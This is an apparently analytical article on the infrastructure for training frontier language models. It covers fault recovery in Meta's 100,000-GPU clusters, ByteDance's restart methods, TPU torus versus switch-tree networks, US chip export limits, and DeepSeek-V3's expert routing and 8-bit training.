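Replacing the broken server can take up to five minutes if the job releases all its GPUs and then gets a new set. Keeping a few spare servers ready removes most of that delay. The time needed to start the software, check the machines and load the checkpoint barely changes with the number of GPUs. The first training step after a restart takes around 200 seconds instead of the usual 20, because the system must compile the GPUs' programs and load the first batches of text.

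Connection set-up is the stage that takes longer as the cluster grows. It takes 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, nearly twelve times as long for six times as many GPUs. Si and colleagues attribute this to two steps in standard NCCL. The GPUs report one after another to a single process, so at 100,000 GPUs the last one waits 100 seconds to connect. Working out the network's layout also takes time that grows with the square of the number of GPUs. Beyond about 64,000 GPUs, the connection queue overflows and some connections silently fail.

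Meta's version of the library creates the first group, which contains every GPU, up to 11 times faster than standard NCCL. But a run also needs separate groups for each kind of parallelism, which may be why set-up still took 200 seconds with Meta's software. ByteDance had earlier found set-up slow on only 2,048 GPUs, where it originally took 1,047 seconds, according to *MegaScale* (2024). Its engineers cut this to under 5 seconds, and to under 30 seconds on more than 10,000 GPUs.

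### A failure every 18 minutes, or every 50?

Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a failure occurs every 18 minutes when training on 100,000 GPUs. If restarting takes 10 of those minutes, 8 remain for training, or 44% of the time. The share spent on new work is even lower, because the GPUs have to repeat whatever they did since the last checkpoint.

The 18-minute figure does not follow from the interruption rate of the 32,000-GPU job. With eight GPUs per server, 100,000 GPUs need 12,500 servers. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, the cluster would have about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues don't explain the difference or show how they derived the 18 minutes, which they attribute to "estimates from our studies" in one place and to production data in another.

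One possible origin is the work of Kokolis and colleagues, who analysed 11 months of failures in two Meta research clusters with older A100 GPUs. The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day, or one every 18 minutes if scaled to 98,000 GPUs. The smaller had 2.34, or one every 50 minutes at the same scale. The match is striking, but neither paper mentions it. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that the larger cluster's jobs put more strain on its GPUs. Meta also had to replace GPUs in that cluster about three times as often as in the smaller one. The larger cluster's failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 over the year.

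In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead extrapolate from Llama 3 and estimate a failure every 30 minutes at 96,000 GPUs. A new cluster may well be less reliable at first than the 32,000-GPU job, which benefited from earlier repairs, but 18 minutes is still the pessimistic end of the range.

### Losing one replica instead of the whole run

Meta's solution lets a single replica fail while the others continue training. This was impossible in the Llama 3 run because all 128 replicas shared one set of optimizer records. Each replica now keeps a complete set, divided among its own GPUs. This takes more GPU memory, so Meta moves some of the records to the servers' ordinary memory and fetches them when needed. With smaller replicas, each failure would stop fewer GPUs, but each replica would have less memory to hold the same records. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

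When a GPU fails, its counterparts in the other replicas wait 60 seconds for its gradient, the length of three ordinary steps, before timing out. Some GPUs may already have finished their part of the gradient exchange, so the leading GPU of each replica checks whether every GPU in its replica has finished. If all have, the replica updates its weights and moves on. Otherwise, its GPUs discard their gradients and repeat the step without the failed replica. This can leave two healthy replicas a step apart. The one behind then catches up the same way as a replica returning from repair.

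This requires an all-reduce that can drop and add members. NCCL runs mostly on the GPU, which is fast at moving and adding numbers but poorly suited to tasks such as working out whether another member has failed or its own network card is broken. Meta wrote a version in which the server's CPU tracks the members, rebuilds connections and handles errors, while the GPU still moves and adds the data. In tests with 2 to 16 members in different zones, its bandwidth stayed within 7% of NCCL's.

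The replicas also have to agree on which of them are still taking part. Before the GPUs were available, Meta tested this step by simulating the full cluster on CPUs and found that agreement took 9 seconds. Its engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds, and the real cluster later matched that figure.

Meanwhile the failed replica gets a new server and restarts. By the time it is ready, the others have moved on, and redoing the steps it missed would only leave it further behind. Suppose the others are about to begin step 100. While they calculate their gradients for that step, the returning replica copies the model from the end of step 99. It has no gradient to contribute, so it adds zeros to the all-reduce, which leave the sum unchanged. It then receives the same total as the others, applies it to the same weights, and finishes step 100 with the same model. From step 101 it trains normally.

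A returning replica must receive a copy of the current training state within one step, about 20 seconds, or the other replicas must wait. Its GPUs fetch the copy in parallel from GPUs in healthy replicas, over a network that training does not use, because permanent storage has only the last checkpoint. The run saves these checkpoints every 100 steps in case the whole machine stops. Since weights change only at the end of a step, the copy stays valid while the healthy replicas calculate. The returning replica then resumes its share of the text where it left off, so the run does not skip or repeat any text.

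Salpekar and colleagues note that Google's Gemini training also continues on fewer chips after a local failure, but Google has not disclosed the details.

### From 44% to 80%

Meta tested the method on 12 replicas of 8,192 H100s each, spread over four buildings, with a model of several trillion parameters. Before the engineers shut down one replica, each GPU did about 450 trillion operations a second, the same as without the method.

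The other eleven replicas were idle for about three minutes, twice as long as expected. A system that smooths out sudden changes in power consumption and a software bug each added 45 seconds. When the failed replica returned, one step took two minutes instead of 20 seconds, mainly because the first step after a restart is slow. Meta's engineers reported fixing both causes of the longer stall, but they had not yet repeated the test. With the fixes, each failure should stop the whole machine for about three minutes in total.

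The 80% comes from this estimate. In every 18 minutes, the machine would run at full strength for 8 minutes, with eleven replicas out of twelve for 7, and not at all for 3:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

(The published formula has 11/18 where it should have 11/12, but the result is right.) With the stalls Meta measured, the same calculation gives about 72%.

The next table applies the formula to the different failure rates, for 98,304 GPUs and a 10-minute repair.

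| Failure rate from | Per 1,000 servers a day | Time between failures | Effective training time, full restart | Effective training time, Meta's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000-GPU job | 2.3 | 51 minutes | 80% | 93% |
| Llama 3 | 3.8 | 31 minutes | 68% | 88% |
| Larger research cluster | 6.5 | 18 minutes | 44% | 80% |

At the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, the old method would achieve 80%. The new method would add 13 percentage points rather than 36, which on a cluster this size is still equal to the output of more than 12,000 GPUs. The benefit is also somewhat larger than the table shows, because a full restart repeats all the work since the last checkpoint, while Meta's method usually repeats only one step.

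### Does the model suffer?

While a replica is missing, each update uses less text. To test whether this harms the model, Meta used 256 H100s to train small models, each with 3 billion active parameters, on 500 billion tokens. After 200 billion tokens, the engineers began shutting down replicas. In the harshest pattern, three replicas were missing at once for 4,000 steps, and this happened twice in every 11,000 steps.

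The loss fluctuated more than in an undisturbed run but returned to the same level, as did scores on tests of coding, reasoning, mathematics and general text. Reducing the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, dampened the fluctuations. The best rule made the learning rate proportional to the square root of the share of replicas still working, a reduction of about 4% when eleven out of twelve are working.

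Salpekar and colleagues admit that extrapolating from 256 GPUs is questionable. The full-scale model had about a thousand times as many active parameters, was dense rather than a mixture of experts, and ran only briefly. I expect the conclusion to hold because losing a twelfth of a batch is a small disturbance, but tests on a small model cannot reveal instabilities that appear only in very large ones.

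### Silent data corruption

Most failures are easy to notice because a GPU crashes or a link stops working. In silent data corruption, however, a chip returns a wrong number and keeps running. The all-reduce then spreads the error by including the corrupted gradient in the sum that every replica receives.

In the 32,000-GPU job, numerical errors of this kind caused 37 interruptions, which Meta traced to seven servers, an average of about five interruptions per server. Finding the cause took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. All 32 belonged to a single expert in one layer, so the engineers could look up which server held that part of the model and test it.

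Usually there is no such trail. Meta also runs the same short training task several times on one server, with settings that should make every result identical, and compares the saved models. Any difference points to a faulty server.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a group test that ByteDance uses to find a faulty machine. For example, the software might split 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, into six groups of four consecutive numbers and repeat part of the training in each group. Suppose the error appears in the group with machines 12 to 15. The software then regroups all 24 machines by their remainder after division by six and repeats the test. If the error now appears in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19, the faulty machine is 13, because it is the only one in both groups. This works if there is a single faulty machine and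 the error appears in both rounds.

### Faster restarts, or redundant work

ByteDance's system keeps training synchronous and shortens every stage of the recovery. It reached up to 97% effective training time in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. ByteDance keeps enough spare servers, with their software already installed, to cover the failures on 99% of days. At the failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 1,200 servers would need seven spares. The GPUs save a checkpoint at every step, which takes less than 0.9% of the training time, and keep backup copies in the memory of other servers.

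ByteDance also prefers a quick guess to an exact diagnosis. When a run hangs, the software compares what each process was doing, finds the group of machines that differs from the rest and replaces the whole group. In one case it removed six machines, and several days of background testing showed that two were defective. Replacing four healthy machines wastes far less computing time than leaving thousands idle during the search.

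The 97% figure does not show that full restarts would work equally well at 100,000 GPUs. With ten times as many GPUs and the same failure rate per server, interruptions would be ten times as frequent, so each would have to take a tenth as long to maintain 97%. But setting up connections takes longer with more GPUs.

Lee and colleagues propose keeping a training run going through failures by doing some of the work twice. Each replica has a list of several shares of the batch, in a different order from the other replicas' lists. At first it computes only one share per update. If a replica fails, the others work further down their lists until every share has been covered, and the software reorders the lists to keep the extra work small. Unlike in Meta's method, each update still uses the whole batch.

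Lee and colleagues' design requires every replica to do, on average, two to three times as much arithmetic per update, whereas Meta's method loses only a twelfth of the machine's output while one of twelve replicas is missing. They have tested the design only in simulations, of machines with up to 600,000 GPUs. In these simulations, it cut training time by 40–50% compared with ordinary replication, in which every replica always computes all of its assigned shares.

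## Google's TPU pods: how the shape of the network matters

Google connects most of its TPUs directly to one another, in pods of up to 9,600 chips, whereas Meta's clusters connect GPUs through layers of switches. Both arrangements can carry an all-reduce efficiently, but they differ more on all-to-all traffic, which mixture-of-experts models produce in large amounts.

### A tree of switches

A switch forwards each packet of data through a port that leads to its destination. One switch with 64 ports can connect 64 chips. To connect more, engineers add a second layer of switches. Each first-layer switch uses 32 ports for chips and the other 32 for cables to 32 second-layer switches. Each second-layer switch also has 64 ports, so it can connect to 64 first-layer switches. The network can then connect 64 × 32 = 2,048 chips, using 96 switches. Because each first-layer switch has as many cables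 to the second layer as to chips, all the chips can send data to distant chips at full speed at once, as long as the traffic spreads evenly over the cables.

A third layer works the same way. It adds 1,024 switches at the top to connect 64 groups, each with 1,024 chips and 64 switches, for a total of 65,536 chips and 5,120 switches. With k ports per switch, two layers can join k²/2 chips at full bandwidth, and three layers can join k³/4. Engineers call this a Clos network, after Charles Clos, who published the idea in 1953. They also call it a fat tree, because its capacity does not shrink towards the top.

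Data takes a short path through such a tree, crossing at most three switches if the tree has two layers and five if it has three. But each layer costs money. The third layer raises the number of switches from one per 21 chips to one per 13 and adds another cable for every chip. Most of the extra cables are too long for copper, which works over about 3 metres, so they need optical transceivers that turn electrical signals into light and back. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, put the reach of the cheaper transceivers at about 50 metres. Those that reach 500 metres to 2 kilometres can cost 2.5 times as much.

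A full-bandwidth tree for 100,000 GPUs would have needed four layers with the switches of the time, and Patel and Nishball reported that nobody built one. Developers saved money by oversubscribing the top layer, or giving it less capacity than the chips below could use. If each second-layer switch in the three-layer example used 56 ports downwards and only 8 upwards, the oversubscription ratio would be 7:1.

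| | Full bandwidth | 7:1 at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 65,536 | 114,688 |
| Switches | 5,120 | 5,888 |
| Cables to the top layer | 65,536 | 16,384 |

The tree now holds 75% more chips with 15% more switches and a quarter as many of the longest cables. But when all the chips communicate at once, each has only a seventh of its normal bandwidth to chips in other groups. The Llama 3 cluster had the same ratio, which did little harm because only data-parallel traffic had to cross between groups.

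### A torus of chips

In a torus, the chips forward the data themselves. For example, 4,096 chips can be arranged in a cube, with 16 along each side. Each chip links to its neighbours on the left, right, front, back, top and bottom. Chips on each face link to those on the opposite face, so every row forms a ring.

Each chip has six links, and since every cable connects two chips, the torus needs three cables per chip. A three-layer tree at full bandwidth also needs three, but many of the torus cables are short enough for copper, and the torus needs no packet switches.

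This shape suits an all-reduce. The chips can add up their gradients around the rings in one direction, then the second, then the third, and hand out the totals in reverse order. Each direction takes 15 steps to add and 15 to hand out, so all three take 90 steps. A single ring through all 4,096 chips would take 8,190 steps. Data moves only between neighbours, and the chips can use all six of their links at once if they divide the gradient into parts that start in different directions.

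A torus is less suited to all-to-all traffic, because most of the data has to pass through other chips. The furthest chip is halfway round the ring in each of the three dimensions, so it is 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 links away, compared with six in a three-layer tree. The links between the two halves of the cube also become a bottleneck. A cut through the middle crosses 256 rings at two places each, so 512 links join the halves. Each half has 2,048 chips, which leaves a quarter of a link per chip. About half of what a chip sends has to cross the cut, so it can send at only half the speed of one link, even though it has six.

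The limit is 8/L links' worth of data per chip, where L is the number of chips along the longest side, so a cube with 4 chips per side allows two links' worth and a cube with 8 per side allows one. In a full-bandwidth tree, the limit does not fall as the network grows.

### The TPU v4 pod

*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes the 4,096-chip pods that Google had been using since 2020. The chips are now several generations old, but Google still builds its pods in much the same way.

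The building block is a cube of 4×4×4 chips, which fits in one rack with the 16 servers that control it. Copper cables connect the chips within the cube. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 links to the outside, 96 in total, which run over optical fibre to optical circuit switches.

An optical circuit switch contains tiny mirrors that steer the light from one fibre into another. It doesn't read addresses or handle packets, so it needs very little power and can carry any data rate that the fibres can. Each incoming fibre connects to one outgoing fibre until the mirrors move, which takes milliseconds. Google sets the mirrors before a job starts and leaves them in place while it runs.

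Matching links on opposite faces of a cube go to the same switch to close the rings, so a cube's 96 links need 48 switches. Each switch has 128 working ports, two for each of the pod's 64 cubes, plus eight for tests and repairs. Google can connect any cube to any other by moving the mirrors in the switches, wherever the cubes are in the building.

The optical switches help most when servers fail. A job on a quarter of the pod needs all 1,024 of its chips, and each server controls four, so 256 servers must work at once. If each server works 99% of the time, a particular quarter of the pod, as fixed wiring would require, is fully working only 8% of the time. With the optical switches, the job can use any 16 intact cubes. Each cube has 16 servers and is intact 85% of the time, so about 54 of the 64 cubes are usually available, enough for three such jobs. Jouppi and colleagues report the same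 result: in jobs of this size, 75% of the pod can do useful work. They also found that with fixed wiring, servers would have to work 99.9% of the time to give reasonable results.

The switches also made construction faster. Google's previous pods could not run anything until all 1,024 chips and their cables were in place, whereas each v4 cube went into service as soon as its own 64 chips were ready.

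Users can choose the shape of their slice, which is Google's term for their part of the pod. A job with a long pipeline might run on 4×4×32 chips, and a job with heavy all-to-all traffic on 8×8×8. For slices with one or two longer sides, Google offers a "twisted" torus, in which some cables that close the rings come back at a different position. This shortens the longest routes. In tests, the twist raised all-to-all throughput by 63% on a 4×4×8 slice and by 31% on 4×8×8.

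All the optical equipment made up less than 5% of the pod's cost and less than 3% of its power consumption.

Most jobs were much smaller than the pod. In a sample from one day in November 2022, 43% of slices had 64 chips or fewer, and only 8% had 2,048 or more. Knowing the size of a developer's pods therefore gives an outsider only a rough idea of how large its training runs are.

### Ironwood and TPU 8t

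Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* describes Ironwood as the latest TPU available to Google Cloud customers. A pod has 9,216 chips in 144 cubes, again connected in a 3D torus. Each link carries 200 GB/s, counting both directions, so a chip's six links carry 1,200 GB/s. According to Gupta and Krishnan's *From silicon to softmax* (2025), if a cube fails, the optical switches bypass it and connect a spare.

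Ironwood's successor, TPU 8t, has up to 9,600 chips per pod and twice the bandwidth between them. Vahdat announced it in *Our eighth generation TPUs* in April 2026, for release later that year. He claims nearly three times the computing power per pod, but this compares TPU 8t's 121×10^18 FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic with Ironwood's 42.5×10^18 in 8-bit arithmetic. Google says 4-bit arithmetic doubles the chip's speed, so the like-for-like gain is probably closer to 40%.

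Google also aims for TPU 8t to spend over 97% of its time on productive work, partly by routing data around faulty links without stopping the job. Google has not published a measured figure.

Google connects pods to each other with a tree network. Each Ironwood chip has only 100 gigabits (12.5 GB) per second for traffic between pods, about 1/48 of what its torus links carry in one direction. Gupta and Mugazambi report up to four times as much bandwidth between pods for TPU 8t. The TPU 8t's new network, Virgo, can connect over 134,000 chips at full bandwidth with two layers of switches.

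Google has dropped the torus for TPU 8i, a chip designed mainly for running finished models. This work is more sensitive to delay than training, because a mixture-of-experts model has to exchange data between chips for every token it generates. In a torus of 1,024 chips (8×8×16), the furthest chip is 16 links away. Google instead connects the four chips on each board in a ring, joins eight boards directly into a group, and uses optical switches to link every group to every other. This reduces the longest distance to seven links, and Gupta and Mugazambi claim up to 50% lower latency for jobs that communicate heavily.

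In November 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two more systems in this generation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, the 8tx's servers use AMD processors instead of Arm ones, and the 8i Max combines two chips in one package.

### NVIDIA's racks and two kinds of network

NVIDIA makes the opposite choice for its fastest links. Its scale-up domain has only 72 GPUs, but switches in the rack let each GPU reach any other at full speed. In the Blackwell generation, each GPU has 1,800 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, 50% more than an Ironwood chip has. Shainer puts the rack's total at 130 TB/s, over more than 5,000 copper cables. Copper avoids the cost and power use of optics, but its short reach makes it hard to extend the domain beyond a rack.

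The racks then need a scale-out network, and the main options are InfiniBand and Ethernet. InfiniBand is a standard that many scientific supercomputers use. Its switches can spread traffic over several routes and add up gradients themselves. Ethernet is the general standard for data centers, so operators already have the software and experience to run it and can buy switches from several companies.

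Standard Ethernet has trouble with AI training because it sends all the packets of a transfer along one route. Two large transfers can end up on the same cable while another cable is idle. Shainer writes that such collisions limit standard Ethernet to about 60% of its possible throughput, compared with 95% for NVIDIA's improved version, Spectrum-X. NVIDIA sells both Spectrum-X and InfiniBand, so these figures need independent confirmation.

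*The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (2026) describes two more problems with RoCEv2, the usual method for moving data directly between the memories of different servers over Ethernet. If a packet goes missing, the sender has to resend it and everything sent after it, and a broken cable interrupts a transfer that has only one route. Links break often in large clusters. If each GPU's link to its first switch lasts five years on average, as Patel and Nishball assume, one of these links fails about every 26 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

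MRC, the network protocol in Azure's 2026 Llama benchmark, sends successive packets of the same transfer over hundreds of different routes. The packets arrive out of order, but each contains the memory address where its data belongs, so the receiving network card can store it immediately. In RoCEv2 networks, congested switches often signal senders to pause so that packets aren't lost. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) explains that this works badly when one transfer arrives over so many routes. MRC therefore lets switches drop packets and is designed to resend them quickly.

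Using many routes also allows a cheaper tree. OpenAI, which uses MRC to train its models, notes that a switch with 64 ports at 800 gigabits a second can serve as one with 512 ports at 100 gigabits. Each GPU's network card then connects to eight separate networks, or planes, at 100 gigabits each, and if its link to one plane fails, it still has the other seven. Two layers of 512-port switches can join 131,072 GPUs, by the k²/2 rule. Each plane needs 768 switches, so all eight need 6,144, or one per about 21 GPUs. This makes full bandwidth at 100,000 GPUs much more affordable than it was in 2024.

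The table compares the highest all-to-all rate per chip, in GB/s in each direction. The rates are calculated from link speeds, assuming 800-gigabit connections and full bandwidth between NVIDIA's racks.

| Chips exchanging data | Ironwood torus | Blackwell racks and a tree |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 200 | 900 |
| 512 | 100 | about 115 |
| 4,096 | 50 | about 100 |
| 9,216 | 33 | about 100 |

The rack is much faster than the torus for groups of chips that fit inside it. The two are nearly equal at 512 chips, and the torus is slower again beyond that. For an all-reduce, by contrast, an Ironwood chip can use its full 600 GB/s in each direction at any of these sizes.

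### How much the shape matters

*On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compares the two shapes mathematically, without tests on real machines. Its model gives every link the same speed, normally 400 gigabits a second, and leaves out queues. A tree has one link per chip and a 3D torus has six, so in this model the torus starts with six times the bandwidth per chip.

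This makes the torus about six times as fast for an all-gather, in which every chip collects the data of all the others, as in the second half of an all-reduce. For all-to-all traffic, the tree is faster in large groups. If their links ran at the same speed, the two would be about equally fast at 512 chips. But the newest torus links are only half as fast as the newest GPU network links, so the torus is faster only below about 50 chips. McClure and colleagues also find the tree faster for all-reduce at most sizes, and conclude that it is probably the better choice unless all-gathers are the bottleneck.

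However, the all-reduce result depends on how the chips add the arrays. They assume that chips on the tree exchange whole arrays in pairs, so that each chip has the sum of two arrays after the first round, four after the second, and so on. For a model with 462 billion parameters and 48 replicas, they calculate that an all-reduce takes 1.12 seconds on the tree and 4.83 seconds on the torus, where the 48 chips form one ring.

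The usual all-reduce, in which each chip adds up only its share of the array, would be faster on both the tree and the ring. With McClure and colleagues' figure of 7.2 GB of gradients per chip, it would take about 0.28 seconds on the tree and 0.14 seconds on the ring, where each chip can use two links. If the torus links were half as fast, the times would be equal. McClure and colleagues note that this method can be more efficient in some cases, but they do not analyse it separately.

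Their second example is DeepSeek-V3, a model with experts spread over groups of 64 chips. An all-to-all exchange within a group takes 35 milliseconds on the tree and 282 on the torus. But the torus figure assumes that the 64 chips lie along a single ring, about the worst sensible arrangement for this traffic. When McClure and colleagues consider a hybrid, with 4×4×4 blocks of chips and a tree between them, the time falls to 17.6 milliseconds. Their formula gives exactly this result for 64 chips in a 4×4×4 torus. So much of the difference comes from where the chips sit, and a group of this size fits in one of Google's cubes. (Inside a larger slice, the cube's outer links lead to other cubes, so the time would be closer to the tree's 35 milliseconds.)

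A disadvantage of the torus is that its performance depends on which chips work together, which hardly matters in a full-bandwidth tree. Scattering a group at random across a 3D torus triples both the delay and the all-to-all transfer time. Arranging the chips to suit one kind of parallelism also usually slows another. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, a more compact arrangement of the expert groups cut the all-to-all time from 282 to 184 milliseconds but tripled the pipeline transfer time from 26 to 78 milliseconds.

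A broken link does more harm in a torus than in a tree for all-gather and all-to-all traffic, because a tree has many equally short routes. The torus handles broken links better for all-reduce. The tree is cheaper than the torus if a switch's price rises in proportion to its number of ports, but more expensive if the price rises with the square of that number.

These times cover only communication, and chips can calculate during much of it. Jouppi and colleagues estimated the effect on training by simulating a pod in which TPU v4 chips were directly linked only in groups of eight, with an InfiniBand tree connecting the groups. The tree needed 568 switches instead of the 48 optical ones. An all-reduce took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long and an all-to-all exchange 1.2 to 2.4 times as long, but they thought training as a whole might slow by as little as 10%. Some of the difference came from link speed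 rather than the network's shape, since each torus link was twice as fast as an InfiniBand link.

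## DeepSeek-V3 and the US limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China, but only those that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. NVIDIA then made versions for China that calculated as fast as before but had slower links between chips. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 of these chips to train DeepSeek-V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed about as well as the leading American models of the time.

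### A limit with two conditions

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to export a chip to China if it reached two thresholds, one for arithmetic and one for links. BIS would normally refuse the licence. The arithmetic score was the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold was 4,800, which a chip reached with 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. An H100 scores about 15,800. The link threshold was 600 GB/s, counting both directions and every connection except those to memory. The H100's NVLink connections alone carry 900 GB/s.

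The apparent reasoning is that a supercomputer needs chips that can exchange results quickly. A fast chip with slow links is still useful for work that fits on one chip, such as graphics, but thousands of them together should be poor at training large models. A rule that restricts only chips with both high speed and fast links could therefore limit supercomputers while allowing other trade in fast chips.

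NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, modified versions of the A100 and H100. The H800 has 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100 (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). The H800 is also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but not for training language models.

This change would have slowed a run like Llama 3's surprisingly little. On Meta's H100s, the tensor-parallel exchanges took at least 0.53 seconds of each 6.2-second update. At the H800's 200 GB/s in each direction, they would take 1.2 seconds, which would make each update 11% longer and extend the run from 67 days to about 74. The network between servers would be no slower, because an H800 can have the same 50 GB/s connection as Meta's H100s.

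### A tenth of Llama 3's compute

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the 6-FLOP rule:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3×10^24 FLOP

Training Llama 3 took 3.8×10^25 floating-point operations, 11.5 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Zhao and colleagues also count the arithmetic in attention, which brings the ratio down to about 10. Both models were trained on roughly the same number of tokens, so nearly all the difference comes from the number of parameters each model uses per token.

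The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours for training. The main stage took 2.664 million, or 54 days on the whole machine. Each H800 therefore averaged about 340 trillion useful operations a second, compared with about 370 trillion for each of Meta's H100s over the 72-day Llama 3 run. But DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the chip's peak speed. It used only about 17% of that higher peak.

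### Routing tokens to experts

In 58 of its 61 layers, DeepSeek-V3 uses 257 small networks, called experts, instead of one large feed-forward network. One shared expert processes every token, and each token also goes to eight of the 256 routed experts. The routed experts hold about 97% of the model's parameters.

A token enters the layer as a list of 7,168 numbers. Each routed expert has its own list of the same length, learned during training. The router multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The eight experts with the highest scores receive the token. The layer then sums their outputs, weighted in proportion to their scores, and adds the shared expert's output.

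DeepSeek spread the routed experts of each layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers, with four on each GPU. Each GPU runs the layer's attention on its own tokens, but most of the experts those tokens need are on other GPUs. In the first exchange, the dispatch, each GPU sends each token's list of numbers to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts. After the experts run, a second exchange, the combine, returns the results to the GPUs that the tokens came from. Any GPU may have tokens for any other, so both exchanges are all-to-all. The backward pass needs two more to carry the gradients.

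With 16 pipeline stages, this arrangement occupied 1,024 GPUs. The other 1,024 did the same work on different text.

### Keeping the load even

If the router spread tokens evenly, each expert would get one in 32. When one expert gets far more, its GPU takes longer and the other GPUs have to wait. The imbalance can also grow, because an expert trained on more tokens improves faster, and the router then sends it even more. In the worst case, the model uses only a few of its experts.

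Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty for uneven load to the loss. But a strong penalty makes the model worse, because it teaches the router to send tokens to less suitable experts. DeepSeek relied mainly on a small correction that the router adds to each expert's score. After every update, the software lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underloaded ones, by 0.001 in each case.

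Suppose expert A scores 0.62 for a token and expert B scores 0.60, and only one place is left among the eight. If A has been overloaded and B underloaded for 11 updates, their corrected scores are 0.609 and 0.611, so B gets the token. The correction affects only which expert is chosen, and the layer still weights B's output by the original 0.60.

DeepSeek also kept a very weak penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. The company reports that the load stayed balanced throughout the run and that no token skipped its experts because they were full.

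### Training without tensor parallelism

Zhao and colleagues write that they avoided tensor parallelism in training because the H800's NVLink was too slow for it. If they had used tensor parallelism to split every layer among a server's eight GPUs, as Meta did, each GPU would have received about 1.5 TB of data per update. Late in training, an update covered 63 million tokens and took about 20 seconds. Receiving the data would have added at least 7.5 seconds, compared with 3.3 seconds on H100s.

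Tensor parallelism would have had a high communication overhead even on H100s. DeepSeek-V3 does about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as Llama 3, but tensor parallelism would still have to move about a fifth as much data.

Tensor parallelism also saves memory, so without it DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways. Expert parallelism already spread most of the parameters over 64 GPUs. DeepSeek also stored many intermediate results as 8-bit numbers, discarded others that took little computation to recreate, and kept the optimizer's running averages at two bytes per number instead of four.

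### At most four servers per token

The eight experts that a token needs can be in up to eight servers. If the token's GPU sent a separate copy to each expert, the same numbers would cross the slow network several times. DeepSeek instead sends one copy to each server that holds any of those experts, and the GPU that receives it passes it over NVLink to the GPUs with the right experts.

This works best when the chosen experts are on only a few servers, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts on four servers. For each token, the router adds up the two highest expert scores in each server, picks the four servers with the highest totals, and chooses eight experts from those four. This means a token sometimes misses a higher-scoring expert on another server.

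The table gives estimates of how much data each GPU would receive over the network per update, assuming that data is sent to every server equally often and that the network runs at its rated 50 GB/s.

| | Received per GPU | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy for each expert | 715 GB | 14.3 s |
| One copy per server | 470 GB | 9.5 s |
| One copy per server, at most four servers | 360 GB | 7.2 s |
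| The same, with 8-bit numbers in the dispatch | 270 GB | 5.4 s |

After these changes, the traffic was limited by the network between servers, which was no slower than Meta's, and no longer by NVLink. NVLink's practical speed on the H800 is about 160 GB/s in each direction, 3.2 times the network's. It can therefore pass on 3.2 copies in the time one copy takes to reach a server, and it needs to pass on only two when the eight experts are in four servers. DeepSeek calculates that each token could have used 13 experts without slowing communication.

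### Communicating during calculation

DeepSeek estimates that communication would still have taken about as long as calculation, so doing one after the other would have left the GPUs idle for half the time. (The table implies a smaller share, but it leaves out delays and assumes full link speed.)

The solution, called DualPipe, has each GPU work on two microbatches at once, one in the forward pass and one in the backward pass. While the GPU computes attention or expert layers for one microbatch, the network carries the other's tokens. Microbatches enter the pipeline from both ends, so each GPU has work from both passes to pair up.

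This schedule also shortens the idle time while the pipeline fills and empties. Suppose each of 16 stages takes one unit of time for a microbatch's forward pass and two for its backward pass. The simple schedule then leaves each GPU idle for 45 units per update, while DualPipe leaves it idle for 14 by DeepSeek's formula. But DualPipe requires the GPUs to store two copies of the model's parameters.

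The exchanges also take up some of each chip's processing capacity. An H800 has 132 processing blocks, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of them, or 15%, to pass data between the network and NVLink, convert number formats and add up results. Its engineers wrote low-level code to reduce how much these blocks interfere with the others. Zhao and colleagues ask chip makers to move this work to separate hardware.

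### 8-bit arithmetic

Eight-bit numbers save memory as well as time, but they are very imprecise. The format DeepSeek used covers sizes from about 0.002 to 448, with only three bits for the digits after the first.

To fit a matrix into that range, software multiplies all its entries by a common factor. If one entry is far larger than the rest, the factor that brings it down to 448 can push many of the others so close to zero that they lose most of their precision. DeepSeek therefore used a separate factor for each group of 128 numbers in a token's list and for each 128 × 128 block of weights, so that an unusually large number affects only its own group.

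The H800 also had a weakness in 8-bit matrix multiplication: it kept only about 14 bits of the running total when adding up the products. In a test with 4,096 products per sum, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software moved the total to more precise arithmetic units after every 128 products. The most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, stayed in higher precision.

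DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models, trained on about a trillion tokens each. The loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit arithmetic.

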